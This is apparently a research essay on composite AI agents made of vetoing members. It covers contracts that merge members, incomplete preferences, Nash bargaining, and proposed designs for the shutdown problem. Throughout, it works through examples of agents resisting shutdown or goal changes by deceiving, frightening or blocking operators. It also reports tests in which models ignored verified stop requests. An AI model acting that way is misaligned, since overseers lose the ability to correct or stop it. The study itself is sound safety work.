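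Suppose several members with random desires hold vetoes, and the default is far more predictable than any alternative. Each member has about an even chance of liking the default best, and one such member is enough to keep it. With m members, the default survives with probability about 1 − 1/2^m, which is 3/4 for two members and 7/8 for three, even with 100 outcomes. If the default is instead far less predictable than every alternative, the probability with N outcomes is about (1 − 1/2^m)^(N − 1), which is almost zero for two or three members and 100 outcomes. The figures in the survival table lie between these extremes because they are for equally predictable outcomes. A designer who relies on vetoes should therefore want a default with predictable consequences.

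The bias towards later choices is weaker in a composite agent, because a member who agrees to wait may not be the one who chooses later. Suppose an agent can take a prize now or wait and pick one of nine others. A single agent with random desires waits nine times out of ten. Now suppose the agent has two members with unrelated tastes. Both must agree to wait, but the first alone will pick the later prize. The first member still wants to wait nine times out of ten. The second wants to wait only half the time, because it is as likely to prefer the current prize as the one the first member would pick. They both agree to wait in 45 percent of cases. In the other 55 percent, the agent takes the current prize and gives up its other options.

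## Does a divided agent stay divided?

Vetoes restrain an agent only as long as its members keep using them. Two members who block each other's plans may both do better if each gives up a veto on the condition that the other does the same. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that members will tend to make such deals until the agent behaves like a single utility maximizer.

### The pizza contract

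Their example, like Wentworth's earlier one, is a committee that chooses pizza. The version below uses invented toppings and utilities.

| Pizza | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | 1 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to anchovy, but they disagree about how mushroom compares with either. The committee therefore prefers pepperoni to anchovy and has no other preferences.

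Suppose the committee will face one of two equally likely situations. Either it has an anchovy pizza and can swap it for mushroom, or it has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for pepperoni. In the first situation, member 1 would gain 2 from the swap and member 2 would lose 1, so member 2 vetoes it. In the second, the gain and loss are reversed and member 1 vetoes the swap, so the committee keeps its original pizza in both situations.

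The members can sign a contract before they know which offer will come. Member 2 gives up its veto over the first swap, and member 1 gives up its veto over the second. Each then has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1, so each expects to gain 0.5, and both sign.

This contract fails if one offer is much more likely than the other. If the anchovy situation has a probability of 80 percent, member 1 expects to gain 1.4 and member 2 expects to lose 0.4. The members can fix this by accepting the first swap with a probability of only 25 percent and always accepting the second, so that each expects to gain 0.2.

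| | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| With the randomized contract | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The contract leaves the chance of mushroom unchanged and moves 20 percentage points from anchovy to pepperoni. Both members prefer pepperoni to anchovy, so both gain, whatever their exact utilities. Wentworth restated the argument in this form in *What's hard about the shutdown problem* and applied it to any agent with incomplete preferences, with or without separate members, because such an agent could commit itself to the same pattern of swaps.

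Each contract fills in some missing preferences. Under the first one, the committee takes mushroom over anchovy and pepperoni over mushroom, just as a single agent with that ranking would. The members have reason to keep signing contracts until no further contract would help one of them without hurting the other. If they can randomize among plans, any plan they could end up with at that point maximizes

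w·EU₁ + (1 − w)·EU₂

for some weight w between 0 and 1. The first contract fits any w between 1/3 and 2/3. The randomized one fits only w = 1/3, at which the merged agent finds anchovy and mushroom equally good and so doesn't mind leaving that swap to chance.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the argument can fail if the members are myopic, hold different beliefs or change their values. A myopic member waits until an offer arrives, and by then one of the two always knows it would lose. Members with different beliefs about the offers may disagree about which probabilities would balance the contract. A member whose values will change may not want to bind its future self, and the future self may not want to honor the contract.

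The contract also has to be binding, since one member will want to break it as soon as the offer arrives. The same commitment problem could lead the composer to veto new machines for the drug searcher. Myopia is probably the least reliable of these obstacles, because a more capable agent can usually plan further ahead.

### Can an agent avoid losses without merging?

Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems willing to shut down, replied that the committee misses out on pepperoni only because it follows a myopic veto rule. Under this rule, the committee considers each swap separately and keeps the current pizza if it has no preference between the two. An agent could instead compare whole plans and reject only those that are worse than another available plan.

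Suppose the committee has an anchovy pizza and knows it can swap it for mushroom, then swap the mushroom for pepperoni. Under the myopic veto rule, it keeps the anchovy. If it compares plans, it rules out ending with anchovy, because pepperoni is better for both members. It has no preference between mushroom and pepperoni, so it may end with either. A merged agent with equal weights would always go on to pepperoni. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley concludes that agents can keep such gaps in their preferences without ending up with something worse than they could have had.

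To avoid losses, agents with incomplete preferences sometimes have to take account of options they no longer have. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to anchovy but has no preference between mushroom and either of them. If it trades pepperoni for mushroom and is then offered anchovy for the mushroom, it has to refuse, or it will end up worse off than it started. Gustafsson objects that the lost pepperoni shouldn't matter by then, since nothing still on offer is better than anchovy. An agent could also avoid the loss by having complete preferences, so the wish to avoid losses isn't enough to justify a policy of considering past options.

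Thornley replies that the question is what advanced AI systems will do, not what rationality requires of them. That is a reasonable reply for an engineer, but it means that whether a divided agent stays divided depends on which rule a trained system follows. Thornley also concedes that an agent that avoids these losses acts to some extent as if it had filled in its preferences, since it reliably chooses mushroom over anchovy in this situation. It might still be unwilling to pay for that swap in other situations.

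*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent following Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Under the rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier point. The proofs require that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, but they don't require the preferences to be complete.

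Such an agent might still fill the gaps in its preferences as it makes more choices. In reply, Petersen distinguishes what an agent happens to choose from what its preferences oblige it to choose. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, its arrival there is predictable, but its preferences would also have allowed it to go for the water.

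This answer doesn't cover agents that discover options they had never considered, so Petersen proved separate results for them. If the discovery adds no new outcomes, no gaps close. If it does add some, a few gaps may close, as when an agent that gave up pepperoni discovers that it can swap its mushroom pizza for anchovy. But some gaps always remain if the outcomes fall into classes and the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class but none across classes. For example, an agent might always prefer a cheaper pepperoni pizza to a more expensive one, and likewise for mushroom, but never have to prefer the cheapest pepperoni pizza to the cheapest mushroom one. These results don't cover chance events, and Petersen notes that the argument about the mule is conceptual and not a formal proof.

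Wentworth replied that Petersen had only moved the problem to the point where the agent picks a plan. Once it has picked one, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. The pizza offers with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent support this. If the agent sometimes refuses the first swap and sometimes refuses the second, it could accept both a little more often and make both members better off. An agent that avoids dominated plans must therefore always accept at least one of the two swaps. Each plan it might follow is also the best plan for some weighted-sum maximizer. The agent can choose any of these plans, but it can't keep both of the vetoes that had stopped it from making either swap.

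Petersen answered that the number of plans acceptable at the start does matter. An agent that finds several plans acceptable has no reason to spend resources moving between them, which could be valuable in a system that humans want to switch off. Wentworth's point seems more important for whether an agent will acquire resources, because the deadlock disappears whether or not the agent's preferences ever become complete.

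Petersen's theorems are also about an agent with gaps in its preferences, and such an agent need not have separate members. They prove that an agent can avoid losses without merging its goals, but not that real members would reject a contract that benefits each of them. Wentworth has since said he is reasonably optimistic about solving the problem for shutdown, though he thinks a new decision rule won't automatically be enough.

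### Sharing a cake

Ngo doubts that members would want to merge into a maximizer of a weighted sum. In his example, two agents, Alice and Bob, each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. As with the $100 prize, a weighted sum gives no reason to share the cake, and with equal weights a tiny incentive could lead the merged agent to give it all to Alice.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose agent to build. But strictly preferring the toss violates independence, so the pair wouldn't be acting as an expected utility maximizer. The loser would also have a strong reason to back out. Either of them might also lie about their utilities to get a larger weight. Ngo prefers procedures that each member does best by following honestly, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose.

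Commenters defended the weighted sum. One pointed out that agents who value cake in proportion to its amount don't mind risk, so they should welcome a deal that gives all the cake to whoever is easier to supply. Suppose a day's flour makes 12 cakes for that person and 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the easier to supply. If they split the flour, each expects 5.5 cakes. If all of it goes to the person who is easier to supply, each expects 6. Maximizing a weighted sum can also lead to an even split if a second helping is worth less than the first. If half a cake is worth 20 and a whole one 30, the equal-weight sum is 40 when they share and 30 when one person gets it all. Ngo accepted these points but said that the approach stops working once the bargaining is even slightly less idealized.

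Another commenter argued that two AIs would want a merger in which neither could do better without the other doing worse, and that every such merger maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answered that in a marriage, partners who make some decisions separately will sometimes make conflicting choices and waste opportunities. They could avoid this waste by letting one partner decide everything while taking the other's interests into account, but the other would be foolish to trust this arrangement. Each therefore keeps some power and accepts some inefficiency, much as countries accept inefficiency by letting parties compete for office.

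AIs might be able to solve the trust problem. The same commenter described a procedure in which two AIs jointly build a new one and watch each other to make sure the new AI runs the agreed code. Each then hands over its resources and shuts down, which leaves no loser to break the agreement. Ngo thinks this would work if the AIs' goals were written out in their code, but not if the code were a neural network that nobody could interpret. An AI could also gain by claiming to be furious when it gets no cake, and then modifying itself to make the claim true.

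Ngo's objection is therefore strongest for members that resemble today's neural networks and weakest for members that can read one another's goals. Competition might favor the second kind. The commenter worried that if explicit utility maximizers can merge easily, other agents will turn themselves into maximizers to join a coalition that is taking over the world, or to defend themselves against one. Ngo thought that simple, readable goals matter more for merging than a utility function does. Companies can merge partly because they all aim at something close to shareholder value. Similarly, a dictator could join a small ruling council in return for a seat on it, whereas a democracy would be divided over giving its current leader so much power.

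### Members with different beliefs

Agents that disagree about facts can still merge, but the disagreement changes the merger. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examines how a machine should serve two owners with different goals and expectations. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the answer with a robot that divides a cake between its owners, also called Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

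If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. This is in effect a bet on the color, which neither otherwise cares about. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out, because its choice doesn't depend on the color. It splits the cake if the weights are nearly equal and gives the whole cake to the owner with more weight if they are very unequal.

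A robot that serves both owners as well as possible has to change the weights as it learns. After it has made the observations o, it chooses the action that maximizes

w₁·P₁(o)·EU₁ + w₂·P₂(o)·EU₂.

P₁(o) is the probability Alice originally assigned to those observations, and EU₁ is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. The second half uses the same quantities for Bob. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the cake. If the owners share the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the weights never change, so the rule becomes Harsanyi's sum again.

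Critch showed that this robot acts like a single maximizer that isn't sure which of two worlds it is in. One world works as Alice expects and the other as Bob expects, and in each world only that owner's goal counts. As evidence for one world accumulates, the robot increasingly serves the owner who expected that world. In Salamon's economy, people who prepare for a flood that never comes lose influence in much the same way.

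These shifts could make an agent bolder or more cautious. Suppose two members start with equal weights and the agent makes a series of attempts to gain resources. The bold member gives each attempt a 90 percent chance of success, and the cautious member gives it 50 percent. After five successes, the bold member has about 19 times the weight of the cautious one. If the first attempt had failed, the cautious member would have had five times the weight of the bold one after that attempt. The more accurate member gains influence, whatever its goals, so a member that a designer included to restrain the agent could lose its influence by being too pessimistic.

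The result assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. As Critch and Russell point out, the owners also have to keep to the arrangement after the bets are settled. By then, one of them may have little left to gain from it. Critch hoped that better ways to share an AI would persuade countries to own one jointly instead of racing to build rival systems. Merging might therefore reduce competition between the owners, even if it makes their shared system more decisive.

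### Easier acquisition

Merging can greatly increase how many acquisitions an agent makes. Suppose again that five members each have an independent 50 percent chance of losing from any proposal, and that each proposal is a way to gain resources. A member gains 2 if the proposal suits it and loses 1 if it doesn't. If each member has a veto, the agent accepts 1 proposal in 32. If the members merge into an agent that maximizes the equal-weight sum of their gains, it accepts every proposal that suits at least two of them, which is 26 in 32. Before anyone knows what the proposals are, all five members have a strong reason to merge, because each expects to gain about 0.59 per proposal after merging, compared with 0.06 if they keep their vetoes.

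If the losses were much larger than the gains, the merged agent would turn down most of these proposals too. It might also give up things a divided agent would keep, such as a power station that only one member wants to keep. But members with many different goals can all use resources, so merging will probably lead to more acquisitions than surrenders. Merging also removes the fixed default that kept agents with vetoes outside the extended version of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

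A coalition that never merges still accepts any gain its members can share. The drug searcher and the composer, for example, could share gains without giving up their vetoes. To preserve the remaining restraint, a designer would have to stop the members from trading vetoes, perhaps by preventing them from communicating or making binding promises. That would also prevent the deals that let the agent do useful work when its members disagree.

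## Will a composite agent resist shutdown or changes to its goals?

Vetoes also affect what an agent does when people try to switch it off or change its goals. The usual starting point is the model in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which has one agent and one shutdown button.

### The shutdown problem

In the model, the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions, one that rewards the agent's normal task and one that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function that makes the agent shut down after a press but gives it no reason to prevent or cause one. The agent should also make sure any machines it builds obey the button, and otherwise do its task.

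The simplest combination scores the agent on its task if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. It is hard to decide how much a shutdown should be worth. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 on its task. If a shutdown is worth 4, the agent will sacrifice some of its task performance to keep people away from the button, perhaps by deceiving them. If a shutdown is worth 15, it will make sacrifices to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening people. Soares and colleagues proved that the first problem occurs when the reward for shutdown is too low and the second when it is too high. A reward of exactly 10 avoids both, but only until the agent's expected score on its task changes.

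A technique called utility indifference keeps adjusting the agent's reward so that it always expects the same reward whether or not the button is pressed. The agent then plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't spend even a second making its machines respond to a press. It can also gain by arranging presses. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, and the agent can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Without the arm, the agent expects 5. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10 without a press, and the adjustment gives it 10 after a press too. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 either way.

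### Who can veto a new goal?

A single maximizer usually has reason to protect its goal. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, it judges the correction by its current goal, and by that standard the correction looks bad.

A unanimity rule protects each member's goal separately. Suppose the drug searcher proposes to remove the composer, or to rewrite it so that it wants new drugs too. The composer judges both proposals by how much music would result, so it vetoes them. It would agree to a change only if that served its present goal, for example if its replacement were certain to produce more music. Under majority rule, two members could remove a third, but under unanimity a goal can survive even if every other member wants to drop it. This is useful if the goal is to protect people, but harmful if a programmer included the goal by mistake.

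In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rational agents need to protect their goals. Means-end rationality requires an agent to take the means to its current goals. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. Preserving a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, but on this view an agent that gives up the goal isn't being irrational.

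One commenter thought this was a dispute about the word "goal". The commenter's worry was about agents that care about an outcome the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and such an agent would presumably refuse to become one that didn't care. Gallow found a bias towards preserving desires, which suggests that many agents would keep their goals. The timing argument also concerns what rationality requires, so it doesn't predict what a trained system will do. Southan, Ward and Semler apply it to goal preservation, so it doesn't remove the reasons to avoid shutdown.

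The argument that means-end rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its own goals is weaker for composite agents, because members can vote on each other's goals. Suppose the members include a composer and a drug searcher, and the composer's replacement would demand most of the computing power. The drug searcher's goal would stay the same, so if it allowed the replacement, it would fail to take a means to a goal it still had. Means-end rationality can therefore require one member to protect another's goals.

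Programmers can change the agent without its members' votes. The members decide only whether the agent will resist, and if the default is to leave the programmers alone, resisting requires unanimity. Suppose the programmers are about to remove the composer and give its computing power to the drug searcher. The composer wants to resist, but the drug searcher vetoes this. If the programmers are about to shut down the whole agent, both members lose, so both vote to resist. Vetoes may therefore make it easier to retrain an agent one member at a time, but they don't make it easier to shut the agent down.

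The members might also agree to defend each other before they know which of them the programmers will remove. Suppose each of two members has a utility of 10 now, and would have 15 if the other were removed and 0 if it were removed itself. If the programmers are equally likely to remove either, each member expects 7.5. A joint defense that lowers each member's utility by 1 leaves them with 9 each, so both agree to it. If the survivor would have 20 instead of 15, each would expect 10 without the defense, and neither would agree to it.

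If the agent copies itself to a backup server every night by default, one member can veto ending the practice. A designer would therefore want cooperation with programmers to be the default, but cooperating can require action. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent running heavy machinery on a building site may endanger people if it simply stops. If the members have to approve each step of a safe shutdown, any one of them can block it.

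### Two members with opposite beliefs

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proposed a composite agent designed for the shutdown problem. One member wants to do the task and the other wants the agent to shut down properly. The agent departs from a default only if both members agree. When planning, the task member assumes that the shutdown button will stay unpressed and the shutdown member assumes that it will end up pressed, whatever anyone does.

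Since each member thinks the other's case can't happen, they agree to a bet in which the shutdown member takes control of the agent once the button is pressed, and the task member takes control if it isn't. Until then, anything the agent does must be at least as good as the default for both. For example, the shutdown member would veto building a helper that ignored the button. Neither member thinks it can affect the button, so neither sees any point in trying. Wentworth and Lorell were less confident of this last claim than of the others.

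The design handles the case of the coin and the arm well. The task member assumes that the button will stay unpressed even if an arm pushes it, so it expects tails half the time and values the coin toss at 5 with or without the arm. It therefore has no reason to build the arm.

The main objection is that the members must hold false beliefs. Thornley pointed out that it may be hard to maintain their false beliefs about the chance of shutdown, and that these might distort their other beliefs. A commenter added that another agent could win money from them. Suppose a person reaches for the shutdown button half the time, and reaching for it almost always presses it. A trader offers to pay the agent $2 if the person's action and the button's state don't match, and the agent pays $1 if they do. The task member is sure that the button will stay unpressed, so it expects a mismatch in the half of cases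 where the person reaches for it. The shutdown member is sure that the button will be pressed, so it expects a mismatch in the other half. Each expects to gain 50 cents, so both approve the bet, and the agent loses a dollar nearly every time.

Wentworth replied that an agent that accepts correction will probably be inefficient in some ways. To remedy this, he would first try adding a third member that has accurate beliefs and wants only to make money on the bets within the agent. This member would correct the agent's odds, but Wentworth didn't know whether it would also bring back a reason to influence the button.

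Thornley also worried that the shutdown member would block investments. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and returns 10 in every later period. The shutdown member expects the agent to stop before the first return, so it counts only the cost and vetoes the investment. Wentworth answered that the two members have different utility functions, so what is bad for the task member need not be bad for the shutdown member. This seems right, but a shutdown member that doesn't mind what the agent spends or buys also has no reason to stop it from acquiring land, money or computing power, as long as the agent can still shut down.

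The default is also hard to choose. If the default is to do nothing, which seems safe, the shutdown member will veto all work whenever it prefers no outcome to an idle agent. One commenter suggested adding a second way to do nothing that gives the shutdown member a small reward. In return for permission to work, the task member could then promise to choose this option after the shutdown button is pressed, and by its own estimate it would lose nothing by doing so.

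Even if the members bargain as intended, neither has a reason to protect the button or the people who use it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the agent wouldn't particularly care if its work killed its operators as a side effect. Wentworth also agreed that the shutdown member wouldn't veto removing the button. One commenter expected the members to lock the button in a vault full of sensors, since both want accurate readings of its state but don't care whether people can reach it. Each member may also have reason to attack the other to remove its veto.

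### Nash bargaining between a task and a shutdown

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* applies the Nash rule to a task member and a shutdown member with ordinary beliefs about the button. Both utilities range from 0 to 1. The shutdown member gets 1 if the agent obeys a press, 0 if it disobeys, and a constant if there is no press. The agent maximizes the expected product of the two utilities. Disobeying a press makes this product zero no matter how well the task goes, so the agent always obeys.

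But the agent still tries to influence whether anyone presses the button. Suppose the product is 0.8 if nobody presses it and 0.3 if somebody does, because a press interrupts the task. The agent can leave the button alone, which leaves a 50% chance of a press, or put some effort into making a press less likely.

| Plan | Chance of a press | Value without a press | Value after a press | Expected value |
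|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Make a press less likely | 10% | 0.75 | 0.30 | **0.705** |

The agent interferes. It would do so even if interfering reduced the value it gets when the button is not pressed by 0.2, since it breaks even at a reduction of about 0.22.

Changing the shutdown member's constant doesn't solve the problem. The figures above assume that the constant is 1. If it were 0.25, the value without a press would be 0.2, and the agent would try to cause a press. A constant of 0.375 would make the two values equal, but any improvement in the task's prospects would make them unequal again. Soares and colleagues found the same difficulty with one agent and two utility functions.

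The agent in the essay multiplies its members' utilities within each outcome, whereas Nash bargaining over whole plans would multiply their expected utilities. With the constant at 1, the shutdown member gets a utility of 1 whenever the agent obeys, so its expected utility is 1 under every obedient plan. If both members get 0 when bargaining fails, the product for an obedient plan equals the task member's expected utility, which is 0.55 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.705 if it interferes. The incentive to interfere is exactly as strong as before, because the shutdown member is indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

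Bargaining over plans can even weaken obedience. Suppose a shutdown would leave the task member with 0.1 instead of 0.3, while disobeying would give it the full 0.8. If the shutdown button has a 50 percent chance of being pressed, always obeying gives a product of the two members' expected utilities of 0.45. Ignoring about 36 percent of presses, chosen at random, raises the product to about 0.47. The shutdown member accepts a lower chance of obedience because the task member gains proportionally more than the shutdown member loses.

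The essay doesn't present the result as a refutation of Wentworth and Lorell's design, whose members have unusual beliefs. In the table's example, their task member would leave the button alone, because it assumes that the button won't be pressed either way and so compares 0.80 with 0.75. Their design therefore relies on false beliefs to remove the incentive to interfere with the button, since the vetoes and the bargaining wouldn't remove it.

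### Thornley's theorems

Thornley has tried to identify which features of an agent cause the problem. In *The shutdown problem*, he proves three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed.

According to the first theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem requires that the agent's preferences be transitive and not depend on what other options are available. The agent must also plan at least one step ahead, prefer better chances of better results, and be indifferent to how probability is divided between equally good results. Finally, it must care about tampering with the button only for the consequences.

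The second theorem suggests that agents with complete preferences will often prefer one shutdown time to another. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and prefers more facts when the shutdown time is the same. Pairing each early result with each late one gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, each early result can be exactly as good as at most one late result. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 pairs, so it has a reason to delay or hasten shutdown in at least 30.

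The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent expects to find 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow, but would rather find 3 today and 9 tomorrow. Suppose it also likes its original prospects at least as much as finding 5 today and then shutting down. By transitivity, it would rather find 3 today and 9 tomorrow than find 5 today and shut down, so it is willing to give up two facts today to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and people usually want agents to be patient.

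Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but he drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. An agent that cares about the danger, or about what people want, may prefer to shut down after hearing it. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

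If Thorstad is right, a composite agent may need only one member that responds to requests in this way, because that member can veto any resistance as long as leaving the button alone is the default.

Tests of current models give this view some support. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding work and gave seven models a way to check that a request came from the operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In a smaller set of runs where the models could not check requests, Qwen's rate on the same benchmark was 47.5 percent, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 0 to 23 percent.

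Knowing who is asking therefore seems to matter a lot, but it isn't always enough. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, and in about a quarter of the failures the model's stated reason was that the task came first. These tests measure whether models obey a request, and are weaker evidence of whether a model would stop people from making one. The models also weren't designed as committees, so the tests don't show how vetoes would affect the results.

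### No preference about when to shut down

Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training agents that have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend resources to resist it. The table shows how many paperclips the agent would make and how likely each shutdown time is.

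| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | **1** (90% likely) | **3** (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | **1.8** |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the actions separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip for both shutdown times, so the agent always allows it. It behaves like a committee that has one member for each possible shutdown time and picks the dominant option. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's members, it can have accurate beliefs about the button. It knows that resisting would probably work, but its preferences give it no reason to give up a paperclip to delay shutdown.

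The argument assumes that resisting shutdown sets the agent back, and that resisting doesn't also give it evidence of better prospects that makes up for the loss. If the agent took successful resistance as a sign that it was powerful enough to make many more paperclips, allowing shutdown would no longer be better in both cases. Thornley expects this to be a minor problem, partly because success after very little effort would be an even stronger sign of power, so the agent would resist only weakly. An agent might also block the shutdown button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down in case this happens.

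Thornley and his colleagues train such agents by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so that the agent learns to vary the length at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly agents spread their choices over the lengths (Neutrality) and how well they pursue their goals given each length (Usefulness). In situations not met in training, agents trained this way scored 11 percent higher on Usefulness than baseline agents with one learning algorithm and 18 percent higher with another. A language model trained with the same method reached the maximum Usefulness and nearly the maximum Neutrality.

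These results show that agents can learn to choose at random between lengths. Outside such tests, an action rarely determines when shutdown will happen and usually only changes the probability of shutdown at different times. The claim that the agent will reliably allow shutdown in those cases depends on Thornley's argument about comparing options separately for each shutdown time, which is harder to test.

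Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent in a simple game can collect one coin before the game ends, or press a button that extends the game and collect two. An ordinary agent extends the game every time. A fully neutral agent does so half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. It would still get a perfect score for Usefulness, because its result is compared only with the best possible result in a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues are aware that this differs from overall performance. The loss matters less if people decide how long the agent should run, but an agent that has to keep itself running to finish a job could lose a lot.

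Another worry is that the agent might trade away the gap, as Wentworth and Lorell's pizza committee traded away its vetoes. Suppose the fact-finding agent will face one of two equally likely situations, and the results of its actions are practically certain.

| Situation | Leave the button alone | Tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| People are about to press it | early shutdown, 5 facts | late shutdown, 7 facts |
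| Nobody is about to press it | late shutdown, 5 facts | early shutdown, 6 facts |

Whether shutdown comes early or late, tampering takes time the agent could have used to find one more fact, so an agent that waits until it knows which situation it is in leaves the button alone. But suppose it can commit beforehand to tampering in both situations. The chance of an early shutdown is still 50 percent, but the agent now finds 6 facts instead of 5 when shutdown is early, and 7 instead of 5 when it is late. The agent prefers the commitment because it is better for both shutdown times, and it will therefore block the button when people are about to press it.

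A designer could try to prevent such commitments. But Thornley relies on agents being able to make a plan and stick to it, because this is how an agent with gaps in its preferences avoids exploitation. In this example, sticking to the plan means blocking the button.

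## Does rivalry between members push the agent to seek power outside?

A bargainer's share depends partly on what it would have if the talks failed. Ada's outside offer, for example, led the bakery's partners to choose the plan she preferred, although the offer didn't benefit the bakery. A member of a composite agent might therefore want money, computing power or allies of its own, even if it never expects to use them.

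### Buying a better fallback

Suppose two members share a joint stock of 100 units, and each values units in proportion to the number it gets. If they fail to agree, neither can use the stock. Nash bargaining gives each member its fallback plus half of whatever the stock is worth beyond the two fallbacks. If the stock is S and the fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, member 1 gets

d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2 = S/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

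With fallbacks of zero, each member gets 50. Suppose member 1 spends 15 units of the joint stock on a server that only it can use. The server is worth 20 to member 1 if the talks fail and nothing if they succeed. The stock falls to 85, so member 1 gets 20 + 65/2 = 52.5 and member 2 gets 32.5. If both members buy servers, the stock falls to 70 and each gets 20 + 30/2 = 35. In the table, member 1's share comes first.

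| | Member 2 doesn't buy | Member 2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 doesn't buy | 50, 50 | 32.5, 52.5 |
| Member 1 buys | 52.5, 32.5 | **35, 35** |

Each member gains 2.5 units by buying, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy, and each ends up with a server it doesn't use and 35 units instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Member 1 gains from buying only because the members share the cost. The purchase takes 7.5 units from member 1's half of the stock and adds 10 through its better fallback. If member 1 had to pay all 15 units from its own share, it would lose 5. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) describes the same imbalance between two rivals who can spend on guns before they divide some land. When they split the gains equally, both bear the cost of one side's guns, but only that side gets a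 stronger claim.

The incentive to buy a server grows with the number of members. If five members share the 100 units, each starts with 20. The first to buy a server gets 33, and the other four get 13 each.

### Threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, studied this kind of maneuver by extending his bargaining theory to situations where threats matter. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarize the model as a game in two stages. Each player first chooses a threat without knowing the other's choice, and the two threats together fix the disagreement point. The players then divide the gains by Nash's rule. Each player therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the final division.

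In the formula above, only the difference between the fallbacks matters. Member 1 gains as much by lowering member 2's fallback by 20 as by raising its own by 20. It can even gain from a threat that would hurt both of them. Suppose both members have bought servers, and member 1 threatens to wreck member 2's if the talks fail, which would also lower its own fallback by 5 units. The fallbacks become 15 and 0, and member 1's share rises from 35 to 42.5. Treutlein gives an example in which the threat game's disagreement point is −3 for one player and 2 for the other, and neither could improve its final share by choosing a different threat.

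But once the talks have failed, member 1 would rather keep its 5 units than wreck anything. Abreu and Pearce say in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is a much bigger problem in Nash's original one-off game than in bargaining that continues over time.

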